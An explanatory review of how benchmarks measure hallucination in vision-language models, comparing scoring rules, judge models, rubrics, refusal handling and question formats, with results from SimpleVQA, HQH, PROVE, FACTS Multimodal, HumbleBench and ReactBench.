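Training a captioning system to resemble human captions can make it invent more objects, as Rohrbach and colleagues found with CIDEr. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, found that the problem can be much worse on nocaps photos with unfamiliar types of object. These are their results for one model, VinVL Base, before and after training on CIDEr:

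| | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Captions with an absent object, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photos | 129.3 | 140.4 | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 83.1 | 87.5 | 21.2% | 32.1% |

On the unfamiliar photos, the score rose by about 5% while the share of captions with a false object rose by half. One photo showed a green bin with an orange face on it. Before the training, the model described a green waste container with a face painted on it. Afterwards, it described a picture of a dog on the container.

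Dai and colleagues suspect that the training encourages phrases that tend to resemble human captions, whether or not they fit the photo. The effect isn't universal. After the same training, OFA Large, a stronger model, made slightly fewer errors on COCO photos (8.1%, down from 8.9%) but slightly more on unfamiliar ones. All of these captioning systems predate 2023.

### Other wordings

The oldest remedy for answers like "a flying disc" is to collect several references. VQA, a dataset of questions about images from 2015, has answers from ten people for each question. Its score, in the simplest form, is

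score = min(number of people who gave this answer / 3, 1)

If seven of the ten people wrote "frisbee", two wrote "flying disc" and one wrote "toy", the three answers score 1, 0.67 and 0.33. This gives credit for common synonyms and some credit for vague answers. But it measures popularity, so a correct answer that none of the ten gave scores 0, and a mistake that three of them made scores 1.

Many early results on such questions also weren't free-form in today's sense, because the model was in effect answering a multiple-choice question with a very long list of options. According to *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022), most studies collected the most frequent answers from the training data and had the model choose among them. A model could answer "flying disc" only if that phrase was on the list.

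Judge models have largely replaced this approach because they can recognise correct answers worded differently from the reference. *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on 608 questions, half of which contain a false premise. BLEU, CIDEr, ROUGE and METEOR, which score an answer by its overlap with a reference, matched human grading poorly. Google's Gemini, shown the reference, agreed with human graders on 93.4% of answers when given a simple prompt, and on 95.3% with a longer procedure in which it first wrote down the main point of both the answer and the reference.

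The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the answers were wrong. The sixteen models averaged about 26% accuracy, so a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with people roughly 74% of the time. The judge's errors were also large enough to matter for individual models. The larger version of MiniGPT4 scored 18.7% when graded by people and 25.2% when graded by the judge, while GPT-4o scored 68.1% and 63.2%, respectively. Because the judge scored one model too high and the other too low, no fixed correction would make both scores right.

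### Broader and narrower answers

"A toy" is true, but it doesn't show that the model recognised a frisbee. A benchmark could give partial credit according to how close the answer is to the reference in a tree of categories. A common formula for this is Wu–Palmer similarity:

similarity = 2 × depth of the closest shared category / (depth of the answer + depth of the reference)

In a small tree with "object" at the top, "toy" below it, and "frisbee" and "ball" below "toy", the depths are 1, 2, 3 and 3. If the reference is "frisbee", the true answer "toy" scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8, and the false answer "ball" scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. The formula measures relatedness, so the false answer gets nearly as much credit as the true one.

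It would make more sense for a test of truthfulness to check where the answer is in the category tree. Every category above "frisbee" is true of a frisbee, so "toy" is true but unspecific, while "ball" is on another branch and is wrong. The scorer can report the two cases separately. It can also ask a follow-up question, such as what kind of toy it is, and grade the second answer, but this takes another query and reveals to the model that its first answer was acceptable but incomplete.

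A cruder approach is to merge the levels, as CHAIR's synonym list does, but this hides errors such as calling a goose a duck. Dai and colleagues reduced 600 object types to 139 broader ones this way.

Some researchers avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions instead. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) tests models on biological and other classifications with about a million four-option questions, partly because it is unclear how specific a free-form answer should be. All four options come from the same level of the classification, so the model can't choose a safe, broad one.

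Numerical answers pose the same difficulty, and judges need explicit rules for them. SimpleVQA's instructions include the example of a bridge whose reference length is 3518.17 metres. The judge should accept "3518", reject "3520" and treat "approximately 3500 meters" as not attempted. A model that rounds to the nearest ten metres without saying so therefore gets a worse grade than one that rounds to the nearest hundred and adds "approximately". This is defensible, since "3520" implies more precision than it has, but another benchmark could reasonably accept both.

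### Questions with more than one true answer

A question like "What is in the photo?" can have several right answers, such as "a dog", "a person" and "a frisbee", and grading against a single reference would reject all but one. SimpleVQA addresses this in its guidelines for writing questions, which call for "Which city?" instead of "Which location?" and "Which year?" instead of "When?" Its instructions for checking questions rule out "On which continents are these animals mainly distributed?" because it has several answers, and questions about the current president because the answer changes.

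Two annotators checked each question independently and had to support the answer with at least two web sources. If their answers differed, a third person decided. Of 8,360 candidate questions, 2,025 passed this check and the other filters.

The rules are hard to follow consistently. Some of the questions began as yes/no pairs from MME, such as whether an artwork is religious and whether it is a landscape. The instructions for converting them give "What type does this artwork belong to?" as a model rewrite, with the reference "Religious". But "oil painting" or "Renaissance" could be equally true. The yes/no version avoided this problem by naming the category.

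SimpleVQA also dropped any question that four models, including GPT-4o, all answered correctly. The best model in the published results, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 52.8% right. Because the questions were chosen to be difficult, this score is not an estimate of how often the models of early 2025 got ordinary questions wrong.

Requiring a single answer makes grading easier but limits which questions a benchmark can include. People ask models questions such as "What is unusual about this scene?", which rarely have a single answer.

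A single short answer also doesn't show why a model failed. If the question is when the person in a photo was born, the model may not have recognised the person or may not know the date. SimpleVQA therefore has a second, simpler question for such items, in this case who the person is. On 569 difficult items, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues asked three multimodal models the original question, the simpler one, and then the original with the answer to the simpler one supplied:

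| Model | Original question | Simpler question | Original, with the simpler answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 56.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.7% | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 55.4% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

Telling InternVL what was in the image raised its accuracy by nearly 15 points, so many of its errors came from failing to recognise the subject. GPT-4o gained less than 6 points. Even with the subject identified, the three models got 30% to 38% of the questions wrong. Most of those errors probably come from gaps in knowledge, so they should not be counted as visual hallucinations.

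### Partly right answers

Exact match and most judges give an answer either full credit or none. *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this scoring misses partly correct answers. The benchmark has 1,680 multiple-choice questions about spatial layout in long videos, mostly filmed from a first-person view. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 answered 200 of the questions, 50 from each of four difficulty levels, without seeing the options. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each answer with the reference and gave 2 points if the key fact matched, 1 if the answer was right in outline but imprecise, and 0 if it was wrong or too vague. A second judge agreed on whether an answer was fully right in 96% of cases.

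| Level | Fully right | Partly right | Strict score | With half credit | With options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: current view | 26 of 50 | 9 | 52% | 61% | 60% |
| 2: earlier views | 28 of 50 | 9 | 56% | 65% | 64% |
| 3: reasoning about changes and routes | 21 of 50 | 12 | 42% | 54% | 56% |
| 4: overall map | 15 of 50 | 10 | 30% | 40% | 42% |
| All | 90 of 200 | 40 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 55.5% |

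A fifth of the answers were partly right. In one, GPT-5.4 said that some pillows lay "side by side in rows" but missed that they formed a triangle. Strict grading gives this answer the same score as a completely wrong one, and multiple-choice grading also gives no credit for partial knowledge when the model picks the wrong letter. The model gave a partly or fully right free-form answer to 37% of the items it got wrong when given options.

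Conversely, the published figures imply that for about 14 of the 111 items the model got right with options, its free-form answer contained nothing correct. It may have guessed the right option on those items, or recognised the answer but been unable to produce it.

Guessing could explain the entire 10.5-point gap between the strict score and the multiple-choice score, which Li and colleagues attribute to the help that options give. Random guessing scores about 31% on the full benchmark, so a model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest would score around 62%, more than the 55.5% that GPT-5.4 got.

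The near-perfect match between the half-credit and multiple-choice scores is also partly a coincidence, because it depends on the weight given to partly right answers. If a partly right answer earned a third of a point, the free-form score would be 51.7%. Publishing the three counts avoids having to choose a weight. Li and colleagues kept multiple-choice options for the main benchmark because a judge model might make the same spatial mistakes they wanted to measure.

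### False additions

"A frisbee thrown from the bench" contains the right answer, so most scoring rules accept it. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, built a benchmark called HQH that counts such additions separately. It has 4,000 questions about photos, 500 for each of eight subjects such as colour, number and position. GPT-4o first decides whether the main answer means the same as the reference, then counts any further claims that contradict the image. This gives three measures:

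- Wrong main answers = responses whose main answer differs from the reference / all responses
- Extra false claims = total number of further false claims / all responses
- Overall rate = responses with a wrong main answer or at least one extra false claim / all responses

The frisbee and the bench would count as a right main answer with one extra false claim, so the response would add to the overall rate but not to the first measure. Results for five of the thirty model versions show how much the order can change:

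| Model | Wrong main answers | Extra false claims per response | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.0% | 0.25 | 40.0% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.22 | 37.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.5% | 0.12 | 38.9% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 0.04 | 40.3% |

GLM-4V-9B had slightly fewer wrong main answers than GPT-4o, but about 15% of its responses with a right main answer also contained a falsehood, compared with 6% for GPT-4o. Qwen-VL-7B got far more main answers wrong than GLM-4V-9B but had a lower overall error rate because it hardly ever added anything false. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

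The overall rate favours brief answers, just as falsehood rates for descriptions do. Shikra, an older model, accepts a tag that tells it to answer briefly. With the tag, its extra false claims fell from 0.33 to 0.03 per response and its overall rate fell from 63.4% to 49.6%. Its wrong main answers also fell, from 54.8% to 49.6%, but most of the improvement in the overall rate came from having fewer extra false claims. Brevity is an advantage if the user only wanted the answer, but it isn't evidence that the model interprets images more accurately.

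Having the judge count false claims instead of grading the whole response on a scale also brought its results closer to those of human graders. But GPT-4o receives only text here, not the image, so it may miss a false addition that the text doesn't rule out.

The opposite error is to penalise correct details that the reference leaves out. *Trust but Verify*, by Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, gives an example from MMHal-Bench, an earlier benchmark with judge-graded answers. A model was asked how many people were in a picture and correctly answered that there were four, two adults and two children. The judge, GPT-4, had information that mentioned four people but not their ages, so it rejected the part about adults and children and scored the answer 1 out of 5. A judge with only a short reference must either accept or penalise details that the reference doesn't mention, and both policies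 will be wrong for some answers.

### Wrong references

Wrong references limit a truthful model's score, as they do in POPE. A judge that sees only the reference can't detect these errors, so it will mark a correct answer wrong and give a confident explanation for the mark.

Yan and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that more than 10% of the content was invalid in both POPE and AMBER's yes/no questions, mostly because of errors in older image annotations. Short-answer benchmarks that take their references from existing annotations can have the same problem. For HQH, a language model drafted the questions and answers from annotations in Visual Genome, a collection of labelled photos. People then reviewed every item and removed those with a wrong answer or an unclear question.

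### PROVE: checking answers against a fuller record

A longer record of what is in the image would help with several of these problems. Prabhu and colleagues built PROVE, the benchmark in *Trust but Verify*, from 5,000 photos with human descriptions that average 136 words. They used scene graphs made from these descriptions, which list objects, their properties and the relations between them. Each graph had about 41 entries. For the dog photo, it might list the dog, its brown colour, the frisbee, its yellow colour, the person, and the person's position behind the dog.

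GPT-4o then wrote 10 to 15 questions per photo, each with an answer and a short program. For the question about the frisbee, the program would look up the dog in the scene graph and return what it is catching. If the program crashed or its result differed from the written answer, the researchers discarded the question. That removed 28% of the questions, and further filters removed about half of the rest, leaving 10,600. People also checked 170 questions and answers about a separate set of 100 photos and judged 98.2% of the answers correct.

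The programs only check the benchmark's own questions and answers. To grade a tested model, a small language model turns its response into a list of facts in the same form as the scene graph. PROVE then computes two scores:

- Helpfulness = facts in the reference answer that the response contains / facts in the reference answer that the question didn't already give away
- Truthfulness = facts in the response that the scene graph or the image supports / all facts in the response

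Helpfulness is recall measured against the reference answer, and truthfulness is precision measured against everything known about the photo. "A red frisbee" contains two facts, the frisbee and its colour, and would ideally get full marks for helpfulness and 1/2 for truthfulness. "A frisbee thrown from the bench" contains a frisbee, a bench and a relation between them, and would get 1/3 for truthfulness. If the model adds that a person is standing behind the dog, it loses no marks, because the scene graph supports that claim.

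| Model | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 85.7 |
| InternVL2-26B | 54.6 | 82.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.5 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 45.7 | 82.8 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest of the twelve models that Prabhu and colleagues tested, was the most truthful, largely because it claimed less. The correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness scores was only 0.1, which is too weak to support a general trade-off between them, although the researchers describe one in which more helpful models often hallucinate more.

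The truthfulness scores also span only five points, and the method isn't precise enough to support strong conclusions from such small differences. Compared with human ratings, it overestimated truthfulness by 11% on average, mainly because the vision model that checks facts against the image accepted too many of them. Without that check, the method underestimated truthfulness by 15%, since even a long description leaves out true details.

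PROVE still agreed with people more closely than the three judge models it was compared with did. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness, while the best judge reached 0.58 and 0.32. But all three judges were small, so the comparison doesn't show that PROVE would beat a strong one.

PROVE's scoring is weakest where a single detail makes the answer wrong, because it compares facts by how similar their meanings are, and "four stripes" is very similar to "five stripes". In one example, a pocket watch shows 8:30. GPT-4o read it as 10:10 and LLaVA-1.5 as 12:00, yet their helpfulness scores were 73.7 and 74.7. Exact match would have given both zero, and so would almost any judge model shown the reference.

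### How far to trust a judge model

A judge that has a good reference mostly needs to compare two short texts. Without one, it has to determine which answer is true. Fang and colleagues tested this harder task with 812 pairs of answers to TruthfulVQA questions. People had marked the better answer in each pair, and the judge had to choose the same one, which random guessing would do about 50% of the time.

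| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.8% |
| TruthfulJudge | 88.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on 812 pairs was within the range expected from chance, and GPT-4o's was only slightly better. These errors can determine the outcome of a comparison between models. GPT-4o's answers beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 40.4% of the time when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge and 51.4% of the time when humans were.

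TruthfulJudge is a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Fang and colleagues trained on 7,100 examples from TruthfulVQA. Training raised its score from 54.2% to 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same benchmark, with the same kinds of misleading image and the same grading guidelines, so the result shows that a judge can learn one benchmark's standards, but not that TruthfulJudge would do as well on different images or questions.

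The form of the judgement mattered a great deal:

| What the judge produced | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between the answers | 54.9% | 57.5% |
| A written critique, then a choice | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| A numerical score for each answer | 47.8% | 72.1% |
| A written critique, then a score for each answer | 43.7% | 55.8% |

Training a judge to choose without explaining its choice barely helped. Asking for a critique before a score gave worse results than asking for a score alone, even after training. Fang and colleagues found that small differences between answers could change the scores a lot. This fits with HQH, where a yes/no decision and a count worked better than an overall grade.

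All of the general-purpose judges in that test are now old, and a current model would probably do better. Their results also aren't directly comparable to HaloQuest's 95% agreement, because HaloQuest's judge was given the correct answer. Still, the difference suggests that the reference answer accounted for much of that agreement.

More recent benchmarks give the judge a longer reference called a rubric, which lists things to check. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Multimodal, which has about 1,500 questions. People wrote a rubric for each image, separating essential facts, which a good answer must contain, from other relevant facts. The judge checks whether the answer covers the essential facts and whether anything in it contradicts the rubric, common knowledge or the image. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

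For the dog photo, "The dog is catching a frisbee" would be essential and "The frisbee is yellow" could be on the second list. An answer that mentioned "a red frisbee" would then fail. If the rubric didn't include the colour, the judge would have to notice it in the image. In one published example, a model's description of an alphabet mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the colour of the artist's name as white, while the rubric listed it as black.

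A rubric doesn't fix an unclear question. Another example shows a locomotive and asks what it is and in what year "it" was introduced, with 1949 as the reference answer. The model answered that this type of locomotive was introduced in 1939 and that this particular one was built in 1945. The judge marked both dates as contradictions, although the question doesn't make clear whether "it" means the type or the individual engine.

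These were some of the results in December 2025:

| Model | Covers the essential facts | No contradiction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 51.1% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

GPT-5 left out more than the Gemini models but contradicted the facts less often. Grok 4 covered nearly as much as GPT-5, and its low score came almost entirely from false statements. A single accuracy figure would not show either pattern. The top three are too close to rank, since the margin of error on their accuracy is about ±3.5 points.

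Rubrics are spreading beyond text answers. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) uses them for models that produce images, sound and video, with separate rubrics for each type of output. In one example, a user learning to crochet asks for a video, and the rubric checks that it shows several patterns. Items like this check that something is present, so an output can satisfy them and still contain a falsehood.

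Even with a rubric, the judge in FACTS Multimodal makes many mistakes. When it reported a contradiction, human annotators agreed 63% of the time, and it missed 22% of the contradictions they found. It was also too strict about coverage, rejecting 36% of the answers that the annotators thought covered the essential facts.

Errors like these shrink the measured differences between models. The judge flagged 78% of the real contradictions and wrongly flagged 18% of the cases without one. If those rates apply to whole answers and are the same for every model, a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as a gap of about 6. If the judge is more lenient towards one model's writing style than another's, the measured gap could be wrong in either direction, and only human grading of each model's answers would reveal the error.

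## Refusals and "I don't know" in each format

A grader also has to deal with responses that give no answer. Suppose a hedge in the dog photo hides the spot where a bench might stand. The truthful reply to "Is there a bench?" is "I can't tell from this photo." A plain yes/no question doesn't allow that reply, so the model has to guess. A multiple-choice question allows it only if it is one of the options. A free-form question always allows it, but the benchmark needs rules for recognising and scoring refusals.

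Refusals can be hard to recognise. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks physics questions about videos, tells its judge model to count a hedged response as an answer if it still settles on something, and to count "neither" as a refusal when the question offers two choices. But "neither" is correct if the question asks whether a yellow frisbee is red or blue. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) instead searches responses for set phrases. Depending on the phrases, this could misclassify "I'm not sure who threw it, but the dog is catching a frisbee" as a refusal.

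### Making wrong answers cost something

Accuracy gives a wrong answer and a refusal the same mark, zero. A guess might be right, so a model that wants the highest accuracy should never refuse. The usual remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −c for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − c × (1 − p)

This is more than the 0 points for refusing when p × (1 + c) > c, so answering pays only if

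p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

A blind guess among n options is right with probability 1/n. Setting c / (1 + c) equal to 1/n gives c = 1 / (n − 1), and the guess is then worth nothing:

1/n − (n − 1)/n × 1/(n − 1) = 0

That makes the penalty 1 for yes/no questions and 1/3 for four options. If a model never refuses, its average score under this penalty equals its accuracy after the usual correction for guessing. But on a four-option question, a model raises its expected score by giving any answer with more than a 25% chance of being right, which is a low bar for a test of truthfulness. To encourage models to answer only when they are fairly sure, a benchmark needs a larger c, and the right size depends on how much harm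 a wrong answer does.

A penalty can change a model's behaviour only if the model is told about it. In a related test, Madhusudhan and colleagues made answerable questions unanswerable, for example by masking the relevant part of an image, and gave models two sets of instructions. One merely allowed refusals, and the other warned of consequences for wrong answers. On questions adapted from MMMU, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 1.2% to 41.7%, and GPT-5's from 4.9% to 37.2%.

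About half the questions were answerable. If the split was exactly even, GPT-5's results work out as follows, with refusals always earning 0:

| | Refusal allowed | Warned of consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 34% | 31% |
| Refusals | 3% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 63% | 46% |
| Score with c = 1 | −29 | −15 |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 95% | 67% |

The warning lowered GPT-5's accuracy by three points, but it also reduced the number of wrong answers by more than a quarter, which accuracy doesn't measure.

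The last row divides wrong answers by wrong answers plus refusals. It measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of refusing when it doesn't give the right answer, so it can separate two models with the same accuracy. It is misleading without the accuracy beside it, because a model that refuses every question scores a perfect 0%, while one that gets 99 out of 100 questions right and answers the last one wrong scores 100%.

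### "None of the above"

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, which has 22,831 questions about objects, their properties and their relations. Each question has five options, the last always "None of the above". For the dog photo, a question about the frisbee's colour might offer red, blue, white and green, none of which is right.

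HumbleBench tests whether a model will reject a set of false options, which is not quite the same as testing whether it will admit ignorance. Choosing "None of the above" means claiming that the other four options are false. A model that can't make out the frisbee in the photo has no more reason to choose it than to choose "red", so it still has to guess.

These are some results from the revised version of the study, which includes models from 2026. The last column gives sensitivity, calculated with the signal-detection formula by counting a choice of "none" as a "yes".

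| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Chose "none" when it was correct | Chose "none" when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.3% | 51.8% | 4.7% | 1.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.0% | 34.6% | 1.6% | 1.76 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 74.1% | 47.4% | 6.0% | 1.49 |
| GPT-5 | 72.6% | 38.4% | 3.1% | 1.57 |
| Cambrian-8B | 55.6% | 65.3% | 28.6% | 0.96 |

Even the best of the large models chose "none" on only about half of the questions where it was correct. This is hard to see from overall accuracy because "none" is correct for 14.6% of questions, so a model that never chose it could still score 85%.

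But the rate in the third column depends both on how well a model tells the two kinds of question apart and on how readily it chooses "none". Qwen3-VL-235B tells them apart about as well as Gemini-3-Flash but chooses "none" less readily. Cambrian-8B has the highest rate of all 27 models partly because it chooses "none" so readily that it also rejects a correct option more than a quarter of the time.

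Tong and colleagues found the same thing when they told 20 open models to choose "none" if the visual evidence was insufficient. The models chose "none" more often both when it was correct (37.4%, up from 25.7%) and when it was wrong (11.2%, up from 5.2%). Accuracy fell by four points. Average sensitivity fell from 1.15 to 1.02, so the instruction lowered the models' threshold for choosing "none" without making them better at spotting false options.

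Five human annotators chose "none" on 67.5% of the questions where it was correct, compared with 52.5% for Gemini-3-Flash on the same questions. Tong and colleagues conclude that humans reject false options considerably more reliably. But the annotators also chose "none" wrongly more often, 7.6% of the time compared with 3.3%. Both sets of figures give a d′ of about 1.9, so the annotators may only have been more willing to say "none". The 67.5% figure is based on 40 answers, too few to settle whether they were also better at recognising when "none" was correct.

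A cruder test replaced each photo with random noise. The open models still picked a concrete answer for nearly half of the questions. Qwen2.5-VL did so less than 10% of the time, but in one case it answered that the sky was grey.

### Questions that have no answer

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,158 free-form questions that can't be answered from the image. Some need outside information, some contain a false premise, some are too vague and some ask for an opinion. A judge model classifies each response as a refusal or not. It counts indirect refusals, such as calling the question philosophical without taking a side.

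The 28 models, all from 2025 or earlier, refused 21.3% of the time on average. QVQ-72B-Preview had the lowest rate, 7.4%, and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision the highest, 55.3%. These rates are probably lower than they would be on unanswerable questions in general, because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. Those five were among the 28. A third of the questions ask for opinions, such as whether a scene of elephants by the water evokes a sense of connection between living things, and most models rarely refused these. Giving an opinion on these questions counts against a model just as describing a bench that isn't there would, though an opinion isn't a false statement about the image.

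Every question is unanswerable, so a model that always refuses scores 100%. Training on examples of refusals raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 28.9% to 98.9%, but the average rating of its reasons for refusing fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10. After another training run, the same model scored 99.9% on unanswerable questions about a different set of images, but its accuracy on MMMU fell from 50.9% to 17.0%. That drop could come from refusing answerable questions or from other damage caused by the training.

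Pairing the questions closes this loophole. *Dr. No* (2026) describes how MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark, gives credit only if a model answers a solvable question and also declines its unsolvable version. However, the two versions have to look alike. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained a small classifier on the wording of MM-UPD's questions and options, without the images. When a question had been made unsolvable by deleting the right option, the classifier identified the unsolvable version 99.8% of the time.

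When a question has a false premise, the truthful reply is to correct it. If someone asks what colour the bench is in the original dog photo, which has no bench, "I can't tell" avoids inventing a colour but doesn't correct the mistake. MoHoBench's rule would probably count both that reply and "There is no bench" as refusals, so readers can't tell from its refusal rate whether the model noticed the false premise.

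HaloQuest grades the content of the reply against a reference. To write its trick questions, people looked at an image and asked about something related to it that nobody could answer by looking. Wang and colleagues later divided these into false premises and missing information, and added questions about hard visual details for comparison. These are accuracies according to human graders in 2024:

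| Model | False premise | Missing information | Hard visual detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4% | 91.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| BEiT-3 | 24.1% | 9.1% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA-13B | 2.3% | 2.5% | 30.6% |

LLaVA answered nearly a third of the hard visual questions correctly but almost never challenged a premise, so weak visual perception can't fully explain that failure. The two commercial models, which were tested only on the images without people, had the opposite pattern and did worst on visual detail. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found a weakness similar to LLaVA's in ten models, all of which scored below 10% on questions whose right answer was a word such as "none".

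### Choosing a refusal and writing one

The same model can look cautious or reckless depending on whether the benchmark offers an option to decline. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models that take video, sound and text together. At first, all three inputs are about the same thing, such as a dog. The researchers then replace one, two or all three with material about something else. Each question has four possible answers plus an option to decline.

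When all three inputs were replaced, human annotators judged that declining was right for about 98% of the items. The models declined between 14% and 81% of the time. Al Nazi and colleagues then asked two versions of Qwen3-Omni the same questions without the answer options. On the items with all three inputs replaced, the two models scored 57–72% with the options and 8–22% without them.

Al Nazi and colleagues' explanation is that writing a suitable refusal is harder than selecting one. A listed refusal indicates that declining is allowed, but the other four options may help too. Suppose the question asks which country developed the car, and the inputs show bells, a train and a cat. If none of the listed countries fits any of these, the model can arrive at the refusal by elimination. Without the list, it might answer a question about the bells instead. The gap therefore doesn't show how well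 the models judge whether they have enough evidence.

He and Chen come closer to separating judgement from help. They wrote questions about ordinary, unedited photos, half of them unanswerable, and removed those whose wording gave this away. Models either got the question alone or had to say whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image:

| | Rejected unanswerable questions | Rejected answerable questions |
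|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, question alone | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Eight open models, asked if answerable | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three commercial models, question alone | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Three commercial models, asked if answerable | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The models could often recognise an unanswerable question but rarely said so unless asked. When asked, they also rejected many answerable questions, so part of the rise in rejections reflects a lower threshold. At least the commercial models also got better at telling the two kinds of question apart, since their average figures give a d′ of about 1.1 for the question alone and 2.1 when asked. The 1.1 is rough because it depends on about nine wrong refusals.

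He and Chen measured the internal state of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, just before it began to answer a plain question. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, a simple score based on that state ranked the pair correctly about 90% of the time. The state therefore contained information about whether a question was answerable, but that information seldom affected the response.

So models rarely refuse in free-form tests more because they tend to answer than because they can't judge whether a question is answerable. This is still a failure of truthfulness, because people who ask about a bench don't usually ask first whether the question can be answered. A benchmark that lists refusal as an option will miss much of this failure.

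Training can change the habit, but the change may not carry over to other questions. When He and Chen trained the same small model to decide whether to answer before giving a response, the share of questions on which it correctly chose between answering and refusing rose from 56.7% to 86.3% on their own benchmark. On TUBench, which has different kinds of images and questions, the share rose only from 53.3% to 56.8%.

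## How scores move when the same question changes format

Measuring the effect of format requires changing only the format. "What is the dog catching?" with four options and the same question without them form a matched pair, because the photo, the fact and the right answer stay the same. "Is there a bench?" and "What is the dog catching?" aren't matched, even though both are about the dog photo, because they test different facts and a model may answer only one correctly, whatever the format. Many benchmarks publish a score for each format, but they often use different questions in each.

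### ReactBench by format

ReactBench has one of the largest published gaps between formats. It uses the same edited photos for all three:

| Task | Short answer | Multiple choice | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased objects | 22.1% | 50.4% | 61.5% |
| Altered attributes | 19.1% | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| Changes between two images | 27.5% | 64.7% | 58.9% |
| Counting | 28.4% | 52.4% | 67.2% |

Chance levels account for a lot of the gap between short-answer scores and scores in the other two formats. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the gap that short answers are much harder and that models still lack the visual grounding to answer freely. But after the usual correction for guessing, the yes/no scores fall to between 18% and 34%, about the same as the short-answer scores. The multiple-choice scores stay higher, at roughly 34% to 53%.

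Even the corrected yes/no scores are hard to interpret. In the published example for altered attributes, the right answer to all four yes/no questions is "no", so a model that always said "no" would get full marks. On the counting questions, InternVL2.5-26B usually said "yes". It accepted the right count 83% of the time and a nearby wrong count 80% of the time. It scored 60% on these yes/no questions, though it could barely tell the two counts apart. When asked for the number instead, it was right 17.5% of the time.

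The short-answer set also has more trick questions. One photo shows a rope edited to look flat, like a ribbon. A short-answer question asks whether the rope is "thin and round or rusty", and the right answer is "neither". Models got under 6% of such questions right. The multiple-choice version asks only for the rope's shape and offers "none of the above" as an option.

Other questions are worded the same or nearly the same with and without options, so Zhou and colleagues' detailed results allow a matched comparison. The table averages these results over the eleven models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. The last column shows the score a model would get with options if it knew only the answers it had got right without them and guessed the rest at random.

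| Question | Without options | With options | Without options, plus random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the (altered) shape, colour or material? | 32% | 81% | 49% |
| Where is the object with its usual attribute? (There isn't one) | 10% | 67% | 33% |
| What is different between the two images? | 27% | 79% | 45% |
| How many are there? | 25% | 48% | 40% |
| What is in this spot? (The object there was erased) | 28% | 49% | 46% |

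Options raise scores on matched questions too, by 21 to 57 points. Random guessing accounts for 15 to 22 of those, and the rest depends mostly on the distractors. In the rope question, two of the four options are "triangle" and "star-like". A model that rules those out has a 50% chance of guessing right. If it could rule out two options on every question, the expected score in the first row would rise from 49% to 66%.

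The questions about erased objects have better distractors. One photo shows a hot dog from which an editing program removed the mustard. Three of the four options describe mustard in some form, and only one describes a bare bun. On these questions, providing options raised scores hardly more than random guessing would. Qwen3.5-9B even did worse with options, answering 26% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% without them.

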